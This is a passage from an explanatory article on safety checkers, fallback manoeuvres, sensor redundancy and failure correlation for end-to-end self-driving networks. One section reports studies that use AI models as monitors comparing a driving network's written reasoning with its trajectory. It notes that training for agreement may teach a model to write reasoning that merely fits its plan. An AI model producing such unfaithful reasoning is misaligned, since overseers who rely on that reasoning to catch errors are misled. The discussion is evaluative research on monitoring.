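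In simulations by Vitelli and colleagues, collisions were close to zero with the layer switched on, whether the network had learned from 300 hours of driving or from fewer than 50. They present this as a benefit, since a team can test an immature network safely. It is also a measured example of the problem with Waymo's crash record, which is that a good result for the combined system is weak evidence about the network itself.

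The layer could also intervene too late. In one simulated case, the learned trajectory had brought the car close to the dividing line, which no rule forbade, when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. Every trajectory until then had passed the tests, and by the time one failed, the car was so badly positioned that the fallback couldn't keep a comfortable distance.

### When stopping is the wrong response

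Nearly all these systems brake when no other option passes their checks. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024), the software tries a list of driving behaviours in order of preference and executes the first one that a verifier accepts. The last behaviour on the list is an emergency stop. It doesn't have to pass the verifier, because rejecting it would leave the car with no command, but this means that the car carries out its most drastic manoeuvre unchecked.

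On a fast road that stop can itself cause a rear-end collision, a danger the benchmarks barely measure. In NAVSIM the following car repeats its recorded movement and can't brake, so the benchmark ignores some collisions that its rules don't count as the tested car's fault, including those that happen while that car is standing still. This is fair to the planner, since a real driver would often have stopped in time, but it also means that a scorer trained on these results learns little about the danger of stopping abruptly in traffic.

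Several researchers give the filter more than one fallback manoeuvre. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) simulates a set of them in parallel over a short horizon and drops those that would break a safety limit. From the rest it picks the one that leaves the widest range of allowed commands, then changes the original command as little as that choice permits. Kim and colleagues designed it for cases where a single prepared manoeuvre stops being suitable, and their simulations include a highway that suddenly becomes slippery. They note that a manoeuvre that is safe over the horizon may not be safe beyond it, and that the result depends on the obstacles the machine has perceived.

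*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) describes a filter that becomes stricter when the learned driver is in unfamiliar surroundings. A strict filter slows a competent driver unnecessarily, while a lenient one lets a poor driver get too close to the edge before intervening. Borquez and Fisac tested their filter on a simulated small-scale racing car, with fallbacks that brake while steering straight, hard left or hard right, and ran 60 laps for each configuration.

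Without a filter, the car crashed on 45 of the 60 laps, on tracks with sharper corners than those it had trained on. With the grip that the filter assumed, no filtered car crashed, and a 30-second lap took about one second longer with the strict filter than with the lenient one. Borquez and Fisac then lowered the grip without updating the filter's assumption. The car crashed on ten laps with the lenient filter, but completed all 60 with the strict filter and all 60 with the adjustable one. Laps with the adjustable filter were half a second faster than with the strict one.

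The adjustable filter estimates familiarity from the laser scans alone, which contain no information about grip. It worked because the sharp corners were both unfamiliar to the network and the places where low grip mattered most. On a familiar bend with a patch of ice, the scans would look normal and the filter would remain permissive.

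## Whether the checker needs an interpretable picture of the scene

No checker can enforce a rule without the facts that the rule mentions, which is the same limit that Borquez and Fisac's filter has on ice. For the rule "stop for pedestrians", the planned trajectory gives the car's future positions, and the car's speed and brakes determine its stopping distance. But the trajectory doesn't include the pedestrian's position, so the checker has to get that from somewhere else.

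Some checks need no picture of the scene. For those that do, it matters a great deal which system produced it. Developers often ask only whether the learned driver is "interpretable", meaning that it produces an intermediate representation, but the answer doesn't settle whether the checker needs a picture or where that picture should come from.

### Checking the command alone

Waabi's *A Scalable Approach to Safety* (2023) describes a check that needs no picture of the scene. Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, tests each steering and braking command in several steps and sends it on only if its values are within approved limits.

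The steering rule in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* shows where such a limit can come from. A car whose axles are a distance L apart, with its front wheels turned by a small angle δ, follows a circle with a radius of about L/δ. At speed v it accelerates sideways at v²δ/L. If the engineers trust the tyres with a sideways acceleration of A, the largest angle they can allow is:

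> δ_max = A × L / v²

For a car with a 2.9-metre wheelbase and a maximum lateral acceleration of 4 m/s², the steering angle limit is about 6.6 degrees at 10 m/s and 1.7 degrees at 20 m/s. The checker needs the car's speed, its dimensions and an assumption about grip, but it doesn't need a camera.

The same check would let the car enter the oncoming lane. At the permitted sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², a car moves 3.5 metres sideways, a full lane width, in about 1.3 seconds. Checks on the command alone can catch a corrupted number, a late output or a turn that would make the car slide, but they can't detect that a smooth manoeuvre will hit a pedestrian.

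### Reading the driver's own objects

The easiest picture of the scene for a checker to get is the one the learned driver already produces. The guard in *Herding* takes detected objects, a map of the surroundings and the planned path from the driving network. According to the paper, the network computes all three but never makes its command consistent with them. Waymo also keeps objects and the road graph explicit so that software in the car can validate trajectories.

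When a pedestrian is crossing ahead, the network may or may not list her as an object, and its plan may or may not yield to her.

| Pedestrian in the object list | Plan | Result with a checker that reads the list |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yields | The car stops |
| Yes | Drives on | The checker stops the car |
| No | Yields | The car stops |
| No | Drives on | The checker accepts the plan and the car hits her |

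The checker makes a difference only when the list includes the pedestrian and the plan ignores her. Waymo's first school-bus cases were of this type, since the car detected the bus and yielded to it before driving on. The Tesla crashes in which FSD wasn't tracking the vehicle ahead belong in the table's last row.

The value of such a checker therefore depends on how often the list and the plan miss the same object. Suppose the plan ignores one pedestrian in 10,000 and the list omits one in 1,000. If the errors were independent, both would happen once in 10 million encounters. But the list and the plan come from the same images and largely the same layers of the network. If half of the pedestrians that the plan ignores are also missing from the list, both errors happen once in 20,000 encounters, and the checker halves the risk instead of cutting it by a factor of 1,000. A developer could measure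 this share by counting how often the ignored object was also missing from the list in logged failures of the plan.

A readable list may also differ from what the planner acted on. UniAD's planner, for example, works from learned vectors, and the boxes that a program can read are decoded separately from them. According to *Herding*, engineers can add such readable outputs to a finished network without changing the driving policy. That is convenient for a checker, but an output added this way can't have influenced the plan. If the log after a crash contains "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead", an investigator knows that the information was somewhere in the network, but not why the car drove on.

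### A second perception system

The checker could instead have its own perception software, as in NVIDIA's classical stack. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues at MIT and two other institutions at first found this attractive and then gave it up. In *Certified Control* (2021), they argue that a checker for a self-driving car should be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive, and that one with its own perception can't be all three. A verifiable checker is small and simple enough for someone to prove that it works, a tolerant one makes few false interventions, and a sensitive one misses few hazards.

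Their example is a lidar checker that brakes whenever more than 10% of the laser points ahead are closer than the stopping distance. It won't brake for a motorcycle that reflects only 5% of them. If the engineers lower the threshold to 2%, a snow shower will stop the car. To tell the two apart, the checker needs software that recognizes snowflakes, which makes it harder to verify. The problem is worse with cameras, because recognizing a pedestrian in an image takes a neural network. Nobody can write down exactly which images contain a pedestrian, so there is no specification to verify the network against, and proof tools couldn't handle networks of that size in 2021.

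Existing systems make different trade-offs. Automatic emergency braking is often simple and rarely brakes without cause, but it may act too late to prevent a crash. RSS can avoid needless braking and still act in time, but it relies on the car's full perception system to locate everyone, and nobody can verify that system.

This argument is about proof, and a second perception system may still be worth having without one. Jackson and colleagues accept that imperfect checkers are useful, and say only that they aren't sufficient to ensure safety. Mobileye's calculation for three systems needs only evidence that they fail independently, not a proof about any of them.

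### Certified Control

Jackson and colleagues require the driver to submit a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate is a small package of sensor readings which show that the action is safe, and the checker examines nothing else. This keeps the checker simple because, as with Sha's sorted list, checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

In their main example, the action is to continue straight ahead, and the evidence consists of lidar points. A laser beam that travels 60 metres before it hits something has shown that nothing solid stood in its way for 60 metres. The driver picks out a grid of such points covering the lane ahead and leaves out those it believes are snowflakes. The checker then tests three things:

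- Every point is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance.
- The grid reaches from one edge of the lane to the other and from bottom to top.
- No gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set limit.

If all three hold, any object larger than the gaps would have blocked at least one beam, so no such object can be within the stopping distance.

A checker that reads an object list can't distinguish a list that omits a pedestrian from one that describes an empty road. With this method, if the driver wrongly discards the laser points on a pedestrian, the grid has a hole in it and the checker rejects the certificate. The driver can't invent points to fill the hole, because in the full design the sensor digitally signs each reading. A bug in the driver can therefore cause a false intervention, but not a missed hazard of the kind that the certificate covers.

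Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model racing car, using falling confetti to represent snow. The checker accepted certificates from which the driver had removed the confetti, as long as the road beyond was clear. When they altered the driver so that it also removed points on thin plastic cables, which represented fallen branches, the checker did not let the car continue. These are small-scale demonstrations without error rates.

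The checker took 32 lines of code, against 2,162 for the software that produced the certificate. This slightly overstates the difference, since two general-purpose libraries account for all but 98 of the 2,162 lines, but a checker that filtered snow itself would have needed that code or something like it. The checker's small size made it possible to prove by hand that it meets its specification. For comparison, Jackson and colleagues cite an operating-system core of about 10,000 lines whose proof took 25 to 30 person-years.

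The guarantee is narrow. A lidar whose rows of beams are 0.2 degrees apart leaves 14 centimetres between rows at a distance of 40 metres, but 35 centimetres at 100 metres. A person lying on the road could fit into the larger gap, and the faster the car travels, the farther ahead it has to detect obstacles. The check also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. Most importantly for pedestrians, it establishes only that the lane is empty now. Someone who is two metres from the lane and walking towards it at 1.5 m/s will be in it 1.3 seconds later, but the check will keep issuing valid certificates until they enter it.

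### A lane line on a barrier

The lidar certificate assumes that the lane's position is known. To check that position, Jackson and colleagues designed a second certificate, in which the driver submits a camera image and its estimate of the two lane lines. The checker tests whether the lines are parallel and a normal lane width apart, and whether simple image processing finds bright edges along them.

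The checker was tested on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that detects lanes with a neural network. The checker caught several wrong lane lines, all of which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. It also rejected good lines when other cars hid them or the paint had faded.

A video of a Tesla on Autopilot showed why lines in an image are weaker evidence than laser points. The car nearly hit a concrete barrier, presumably because its software mistook sunlight reflected along the barrier for a lane line. In the one image that Jackson and colleagues tested, the lines weren't parallel enough to pass the check. They accept that another such reflection might pass, so they added a third certificate that also contains lidar points along each line, which the checker uses to test whether the line lies on the ground. On the model car, the checker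 correctly rejected a strip of tape raised on a platform that looked like a normal lane line in the camera image. However, the driver still had to calculate where the ground was, and the checker couldn't test that calculation.

Jackson and colleagues assume that engineers can logically justify the driver's design, and they contrast this with end-to-end networks, whose behaviour may be unpredictable in new situations. The lidar certificate doesn't seem to depend on that assumption, because it contains evidence about the road rather than the driver's reasons. A separate program could select the laser points for whatever path an end-to-end network proposes, and a mistake in that program would at worst stop the car needlessly. This check could therefore work even if no one can interpret the driving network. But the car would need a sensor that measures distance directly, and Tesla's cars have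 only cameras.

### Waabi's claim

In an announcement with the truck maker Volvo, Waabi (2025) called its driver "the only interpretable and verifiable end-to-end AI model" that truly generalizes. In Observer's *How Waabi’s Raquel Urtasun Is Building One A.I. Brain to Drive Trucks* (2026), Urtasun, the company's founder, criticises networks that turn sensor data directly into an action without explicit reasoning. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Waabi's software can be trained end to end but is modular, and engineers use its readable intermediate representations to trace and validate each decision.

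This description fits two different designs. In the first, Waabi's planner would receive only the readable representation, so an engineer could correct an error in it, rerun the planner and see whether the decision changes. But the planner would lose whatever the format leaves out, such as a van's brake lights. In the second, the planner would also receive learned vectors, as in Waymo's design, so the readable part would explain only some of its behaviour. Waabi's *Redefining safety* describes the driver as "fully interpretable", so that Waabi "can see exactly why a decision was made". Only the first design comes close to supporting that claim, and even there a neural planner could weigh the objects in a way that nobody can follow.

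"Verifiable" is a stronger claim than "interpretable", and Waabi has published less to support it. Waabi's *Intelligence in motion* calls for validation and verification before deployment, and it lists lidar, cameras, radar and detailed maps, which would be enough for most of the checks discussed here. Neither page names a property that Waabi has verified or describes a program that compares the trajectory with the representation. The most concrete safeguards are the limits on commands and the commitment that the truck can reach a safe state after any single fault, both in the 2023 document. These deal mainly with faults and implausible outputs.

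Torc, another developer of self-driving trucks, trains separate perception, prediction and planning modules end to end and adds deterministic, rule-based guardrails. Torc argues that these rules are verifiable because people wrote them by hand. The rules themselves are, but a rule that stops the truck for every pedestrian in the list of detected objects is only as reliable as that list, which a trained network produces.

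Waabi's design also has no driverless record on public roads to substitute for a published explanation. Its trucks have driven in Texas with safety drivers since 2023. Nichols (2026), in *Waabi COO says company’s autonomous trucks are ready for deployment*, reports that chief operating officer Lior Ron expects deployment by 2027, once Volvo has completed its technical validation.

### Written reasoning as a description

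Some driving networks now describe the scene in words. Alpamayo 1.5, the open NVIDIA model, writes a short statement such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red" and then outputs a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. A checker could compare this text with the trajectory, as it could with Alpamayo 2 Super's action labels.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested this idea on 150 pairs of statements and trajectories from simulated drives. They first judged the statements separately from the trajectories, counting a statement as reliable if it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and gave a reason that made sense. Only 100 of the 150 passed. In 43 of the 50 failures, the statement mentioned something that the camera images didn't support, such as a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. Statements about keeping the lane were reliable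 in 61 of 75 cases, compared with 16 of 42 for statements about changing lanes.

Of the 100 reliable statements, 26 came with a trajectory that did not match. Seven of these 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, although most mismatched trajectories were safe.

Yu and colleagues then built automatic monitors to find the mismatches. The simplest looks for set phrases in the text and compares them with the car's motion. The others use an AI model to score how well the text and the trajectory agree. In some versions the model receives only the car's positions and speeds. In others it also receives the car's position relative to its lane, which the monitor takes from a detailed map.

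| Monitor | Mismatches found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set phrases | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without lane positions | 18 | 15 | Not measured |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with lane positions | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with lane positions | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with lane positions | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14, with lane positions | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

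The lane positions helped because words like "left" make sense only relative to the road. In one case the statement was to nudge left around a rubbish bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road was bending right. Within its lane, the car had moved left as stated, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Some of the remaining errors concerned "keep distance", which the monitor couldn't judge properly because it had no information about the vehicle ahead. So the checker still needs a picture of the scene even when it has written reasoning.

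The monitors are also too slow or too inaccurate for use on the road. The car makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds, but at 20 m/s it travels 75 metres while the DeepSeek model checks one. The set-phrase monitor is easily fast enough, but it missed 17 of the 26 mismatches. Yu and colleagues timed several AI judges, and only Jev, which returns a probability for each possible score instead of writing text, roughly kept up. Almost half of its alarms were false. The best monitor in the table flagged seven of the nine unsafe trajectories, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones.

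### Why agreement isn't enough

If Alpamayo fails to detect a pedestrian, it may output a description of a clear road and a plan to drive on. These outputs agree, but because they come from the same network and images, they can share a mistake, just as an object list and a plan can.

Yu and colleagues' data include such agreement. Two of the nine unsafe trajectories in the main test matched reliable statements, as did five of 15 in a second set that they picked by hand from hazardous scenes. Their monitor also had an easier task than one in a car would, because people had already removed the unreliable statements, including those paired with eight of the 17 unsafe trajectories among all 150 pairs. The numbers are small, and a single annotator labelled most of the pairs. On the hand-picked set, a second annotator agreed on whether the statement was reliable in only 13 of 19 cases.

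It is also uncertain whether the text influences the plan at all. Yu and colleagues cite VLADriveBench, which intervened on the written reasoning of several models and found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning shaped its driving, while ORION's had no causal role. NVIDIA also trained an earlier Alpamayo model with rewards for agreement between its reasoning and its actions. This may teach a model to follow its own reasoning, but it could also teach it to write whatever fits the plan, which would make agreement even weaker evidence.

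A contradiction between the two outputs is more informative because at least one of them needs explaining, and the checker can detect it without knowing which is wrong.

### Alarms for unfamiliar scenes

Another kind of checker tests whether the input resembles the network's training data, without identifying objects in the scene. SelfOracle, for example, uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar kinds of images less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar scene.

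Yu and colleagues trained two versions of SelfOracle on 125,969 images from ordinary drives and set the threshold so that about 5% of normal driving would raise an alarm. One version flagged three of the nine unsafe trajectories and 16 of the 91 safe ones. The other flagged none of the unsafe trajectories and three of the safe ones. Even these results may overstate the method's performance, because the simulator draws distorted images when the car leaves the recorded route, and these distortions, which don't occur on a real road, help SelfOracle detect the departure.

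Better alarms probably exist, but they would have the same problem, because unfamiliarity is not the same as danger. A carnival float in the next lane is unfamiliar but usually harmless, while a child behind a parked van on a sunny street is a hazard in a scene that looks like thousands of others, and a network that misses the child may still be very confident. Such an alarm also doesn't locate the danger, so it can't justify a particular manoeuvre. It makes more sense as a reason to drive more cautiously, which is how Borquez and Fisac use it.

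### Which checks need what

| Check | Scene information it needs | Suitable source |
|---|---|---|
| Commands stay within the limits of the tyres and arrive on time | None | The car's speed, dimensions and clock |
| The input resembles the training data | None that people can read | Sensor data and a learned alarm |
| The trajectory matches the stated manoeuvre | Lanes, and often other vehicles | A map and the driver's own outputs |
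| The car stops for a pedestrian or red light that the network has detected | Objects and signals | The driver's own outputs |
| No solid object is in the path within the stopping distance | Distances, without names for the objects | Lidar or radar data that bypass the network |
| The car stops for a pedestrian or red light that the network has missed | Objects and signals | A separate perception system |

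An interpretable driver is thus enough for catching bad decisions about things the network has noticed, and unnecessary for finding solid objects already in the path. It doesn't help with a pedestrian whom the network has missed and who is still on the kerb. The checker has to recognize her as a person and predict that she will step out. No simple measurement can do that, so Jackson and colleagues' difficulty with verifying perception applies here too. Laser points can't reveal a missed red light, because they record a lamp's shape but not its colour. Even a checker with completely separate software would normally need a camera to read the light, and the same low sun could blind that camera too.

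## Whether the checker needs its own sensors

If low sun washes a pedestrian out of the driving policy's camera image, a checker that uses the same image can't detect the pedestrian either. The usual remedy for such common-cause failures is to give the checker its own channel, meaning its own sensors and the software that interprets them. How much this helps depends on what the two channels still share, and the car also needs a rule for when they disagree.

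### What a camera has to infer

Glare, fog and dirt degrade the camera image. An overturned trailer can appear clearly in the image, but the driving network may not respond to it if the training data contained none. A second camera network trained on the same recordings would probably also fail to respond to it. A laser pulse reflects off the trailer whether or not a network recognizes it.

A camera also doesn't measure distance. A van 2 metres tall at 60 metres fills as many pixels as a van 2.2 metres tall at 66 metres, so the software has to infer the distance from the type of van, the road surface, or the way the image changes over time. Lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a light pulse, which returns from 60 metres after 0.4 microseconds. Radar measures closing speed directly, from the change in the frequency of its echo, whereas camera software has to calculate it by comparing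 two distance estimates. If the estimates are half a second apart and each is a metre off in opposite directions, the calculated speed is wrong by 4 m/s.

*A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) tests what each sensor contributes by leaving out one at a time while a racing car chases another for 315 seconds. Position errors clearly grew without lidar, as did the speed error without radar. Cameras were the least accurate at measuring distance but let the system track the other car from farther away. This was a single chase on a racetrack, so it doesn't show how well the sensors detect pedestrians.

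Lidar and radar have their own weaknesses, catalogued in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026). Fog, rain and snow scatter lidar's light, very dark surfaces absorb it, and dirt can block the sensor's window. Radar works well in darkness and fog, but its signal can bounce off walls and produce ghost objects.

Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that they still make different mistakes, because cameras miss objects while lidar reports objects that aren't there. However, fog shortens lidar's range, so in thick fog both could miss the same van. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors. By that standard, pairing a camera with lidar provides good redundancy at night but poor redundancy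 in fog.

### What a small correlation costs

Suppose each of two channels fails with probability ε in any hour, and the car is in danger only when both fail. If the failures are independent, that happens with probability ε². The correlation ρ (rho) measures how far the channels depart from independence. It is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. By definition, it equals the joint failure probability minus ε², divided by ε(1 − ε), so:

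> P(both fail) = ε² + ρε(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.001 and ρ = 0.01, the first term is one in a million and the second is about ten in a million, so both channels fail together about eleven times as often as independent ones would. A shared cause that defeats both channels in one hour out of 100,000 is enough to produce a correlation of 0.01, although it accounts for only 1% of each channel's failures.

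| Correlation | Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 hours fail together about once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 hours |
| 0.001 | 500,000 hours |
| 0.01 | 91,000 hours |
| 0.1 | 9,900 hours |
| 0.6 | 1,700 hours |

When the correlation ρ between two channels' failures is much larger than each channel's failure probability ε, two channels are only about 1/ρ times better than one, however reliable each is. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, note that even a correlation of 0.01 limits the gain to a factor of 100.

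They measured far higher correlations between neural networks. They trained pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten letters or the subjects of small photographs, and the correlation between the two networks' errors was between 0.57 and 0.74. Changing the design of one network made almost no difference. Giving the networks separate training data helped most, lowering the correlation for letters from 0.71 to 0.58. At 0.58, when one network misread a letter, the other misread it about 62% of the time, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent.

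Gottschalk and colleagues also imitated different sensors by showing the networks three-dimensional digits from different directions. This reduced the correlation more effectively, but the errors were still far from independent. They warn that the results don't carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ much more than two views of a digit. But the experiments show that separately trained networks can share most of their mistakes, so a developer who claims independence should have to demonstrate it.

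Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Running Mobileye's two channels side by side for 100,000 hours could expose a strong dependence but could easily miss a weak one. With the numbers above and a correlation of 0.01, the channels would fail together 1.1 times on average in that time, and about a third of such tests would record no joint failure.

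The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) uses the example of a sensor that detects an object in 59 of 60 frames to argue that a lapse with no effect on safe driving shouldn't count. Counting every such lapse could also hide a common cause, because thousands of unrelated one-frame lapses would make the channels look nearly independent even if the same fog caused all the long outages.

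### What separate channels still share

The cheapest independent channel is an emergency-braking path based on radar or lidar. It needs little or no training, so gaps in the driver's training data don't affect it. But the car often uses the same radar or lidar to drive, so if the sensor fails, the driver gets worse and the check is lost at the same time. The sensor is therefore best used as a backup for a driver that can manage without it. Carmakers such as Nissan, which plans to add lidar to Wayve's driver, have to decide whether to use the sensor for driving or for checking.

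Mobileye's True Redundancy goes much further. *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) explains that the camera channel and the radar-lidar channel must each detect everything relevant and build a complete model of the surroundings. Each model then goes through RSS separately. Shashua compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at the same moment.

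Mobileye says that a car with fused sensors needs hundreds of millions of hours of validation data for every software update, while Mobileye's own channels need only tens of thousands. This reduction depends on the channels failing independently. If tests show that each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, two independent channels would fail together once in 100 million hours, but two channels whose failures have a correlation of 0.01 would fail together about once in a million hours.

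Even with True Redundancy, the two sensing channels share several parts of the design. eeNews Automotive's *Mobileye gives a glimpse of its future technology* lists detailed maps and RSS alongside the two sensing subsystems. If both channels rely on a map that puts a lane in the wrong place, both will be wrong. If engineers set the braking rate that RSS assumes for the car in front too low, both channels will accept too small a gap.

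Training labels may also link the camera's failures to the lidar's. In their 2024 presentation, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe generating labels automatically and mention a powerful 360-degree lidar as an aid. This is an efficient way to teach a camera network about distance. But if a very dark object returns no laser echo, the labels may leave it out, and the camera network may learn to ignore objects of that kind. Mobileye could prevent this by having people check such cases.

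Separate computers and power supplies, such as Tesla's two chips, don't help if both computers receive the same bad data. Possenti and colleagues describe cameras that freeze on the last good image and sensors that deliver data late. Their test software simulates camera delays of up to 0.8 seconds. A car approaching a stopped van at 20 m/s travels 16 metres in 0.8 seconds.

| Design | What is separate | What usually stays shared |
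|---|---|---|
| Radar or lidar braking path | The check's software, and sometimes its sensor | The car's estimate of its own speed and path, test scenarios, brakes |
| Camera system and radar-lidar system | Sensors, models of the surroundings, development fleets | Maps and the car's position on them, safety settings, test scenarios, possibly some training labels, brakes and steering |
| Two computers with separate power | Chips and power supply | Sensors, network, training data, maps, the car's position, test scenarios, brakes and steering |

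Test scenarios appear in every row because a company usually has one list of situations to test. If that list omits a person lying in the road at night, no channel has been tested on it. Brakes and steering appear because Hanselaar and colleagues count the low-level controllers and actuators among the parts that redundant driving channels share. If the tyres have less grip than both channels assume, the car won't stop in time even when both detect the van correctly.

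### The dispute over cameras alone

According to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, developers agreed for nearly two decades that a self-driving car needs several kinds of sensors to make up for each other's weaknesses. Tesla broke with that consensus, arguing that cameras collect enough information because people drive by sight, and that the remaining problem is interpreting that information.

Elon Musk made a second argument in August 2025, replying to Uber's chief executive, who had said he thought combining cameras, radar and lidar was right but that he might be proven wrong. Musk said lidar and radar make cars less safe because they sometimes contradict the cameras. In a post quoted by Teslarati, he asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He said Tesla had turned off its radars because of this problem, and that the same problem kept Waymo's cars from driving on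 highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024. According to Electrek, Tesla engineers reportedly tried to persuade Musk to keep radar, but he overruled them.

Musk's complaint about radar has some basis in physics. A radar with poor vertical resolution can't easily distinguish a bridge from a car stopped under it. Software then risks either braking needlessly for bridges or ignoring stationary objects. Newer radars reduce the problem. AEE Mobility's *Mobileye* reports that the company's imaging radar has enough vertical resolution to pick out a stationary vehicle under a bridge. Musk gave no figures for how often radar had caused needless braking in Teslas, so outsiders can't tell how large the problem was.

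Whether a sensor with many false alarms is worth having depends on how much harm the alarms cause. Suppose the cameras miss a stopped vehicle once in 10,000 hours. A radar would catch it, but would also cause ten needless hard stops in that time. If one needless stop in 100 led to a rear-end crash, the radar would cause one crash for every ten it prevented. If one in five did, it would cause two for every one it prevented. Tesla could publish these two rates, which would do more to settle the argument than debating which sensor wins.

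Waymo argues that no amount of training can recover what the sensors didn't record. "The AI can only make sense of what it sees," Thirumalai told Axios. While training its models, Waymo found that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with any of them removed. It didn't publish the measurements, and it has an interest in defending its expensive sensors. The crashes in glare and dust that NHTSA is investigating fit Waymo's argument, but they don't establish how often camera-only cars fail.

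*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) gives partial support to both sides. It compares five learned drivers in closed-loop tests with corrupted camera data, corrupted lidar data, or both. With bad camera data, the best driver, which used both sensors, scored 10.5 points higher than an established design that also combines them. With bad lidar data, it scored 8.5 points higher. The drivers with only one sensor ranked in the middle, which suggests that combining sensors badly can be worse than using one. The lidar-only driver often ran red lights, as one would expect.

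Most of this dispute is about the driver, not the checker. People can drive by sight, which suggests that a camera-only driver could become as good as an attentive human, but not that a camera-only checker would work when glare has already caused that driver to fail. Waymo's finding shows only that extra sensors help the driver.

### When the channels disagree

Musk's question still needs an answer in any car with two channels. Hanselaar and colleagues explain that a disagreement shows that at least one channel is probably wrong, but not which one, because neither has direct access to the truth. A third channel can break the tie, as in Mobileye's primary-guardian-fallback design. With two, the carmaker has to choose a rule:

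- If the car brakes when either channel detects an obstacle, it misses only the obstacles that both miss, but it brakes for the false alarms of both.
- If it brakes only when both agree, false alarms become rare, but a miss by either channel is enough to cause a crash.
- If one channel has priority, the car keeps that channel's errors, and the other is useful only when the first reports a fault.

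The choice is easier when the object is far away. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s when its radar reports a stationary object 80 metres ahead that the cameras don't detect. The car can brake gently at 2 m/s² for 1.5 seconds while both sensors collect more data. It will then be 52 metres from the object and travelling at 17 m/s, and braking at a moderate 4 m/s² will stop it in about 36 metres. If the report comes at 40 metres, the same delay leaves only 12 metres, and stopping takes 18 metres even at 8 m/s². At that range the car can't wait for more data, so it has to follow a rule that engineers chose beforehand.

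The car should also ignore disagreements that don't matter. Hanselaar and colleagues note that a system that compares two complete models of the scene keeps triggering on trivial differences, such as slightly different outlines for a parked car. They describe an alternative in which the planner uses only space that both channels mark as free. The car then steers around a falsely detected object or slows down for it early, so it rarely needs an emergency stop. However, engineers have to develop the two channels more closely together, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

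Some disagreements reveal a fault that neither channel could detect alone. If a knock turns a camera by one degree, a van 60 metres away appears about a metre to one side of its true position. Possenti and colleagues point out that every sensor can still seem to be working normally, and they suggest comparing the sensors with each other to find the fault.

If the car can identify the broken channel, Shashua says, it can continue on the other one, whereas a car with fused sensors would have to stop immediately. A car driving on one channel has no check, so it shouldn't continue for long. A channel that fails once in 1,000 hours has about a one in 6,000 chance of failing during the ten minutes it might take to leave a motorway, but a one in 100 chance over a ten-hour day.

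### When the checker detects too much

A checker with its own sensors also detects things the driver has good reason to ignore. Lidar picks up steam from a manhole and a plastic bag blowing across the road. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* gives the example of large metal plates on the road, which can confuse radar. A driver with cameras can recognize all of these as harmless, but a checker without cameras detects only a cluster of echoes in the car's path.

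If a car on fast roads encountered one such thing an hour, it would encounter 10,000 in 10,000 hours. To meet NVIDIA's illustrative target of one false emergency braking in that time, the checker could be wrong about only one of them.

The checker could use the driver's classification of the echoes as steam, but then it would depend on the cameras again. Jackson and colleagues' lidar check avoids this dependence for snow, but not for a bag or a dense cloud of steam. Comparing lidar with radar helps with steam, because radar passes through it. But people reflect radar much more weakly than cars do, so a checker that dismissed every weak radar echo could miss a child.

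Engineers can instead limit the checker to large objects. It would then ignore bags and metal plates but still brake for a pedestrian standing in the glare, because she is tall enough for the lidar to register as an obstacle. It might ignore her if she had fallen, because she might then be no higher than a bag.

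## Traffic rules learned in training or enforced on the road

A driving policy that learned by imitating people will probably roll past stop signs even when the car detects them perfectly, because most drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely. Better sensors wouldn't help, so the developer has to train the policy to follow the rule or add a checker that enforces it on the road.

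### Rolling stops

A network trained by imitation learns which trajectory a human would most probably take, given the video so far. In their 2024 presentation, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz write that this objective favors "common & incorrect" over "rare & correct", which they call the "AV alignment" problem. Their examples are rolling stops, drivers who cut in line, and reckless drivers.

Suppose 95 of every 100 drivers roll over the stop line at 2 m/s and five stop. A network that picks the most probable trajectory rolls every time, and one that samples from its learned distribution rolls 95% of the time. A network trained to minimize the average squared error learns the average speed of 1.9 m/s and also rolls every time. More data of the same kind would not change these results.

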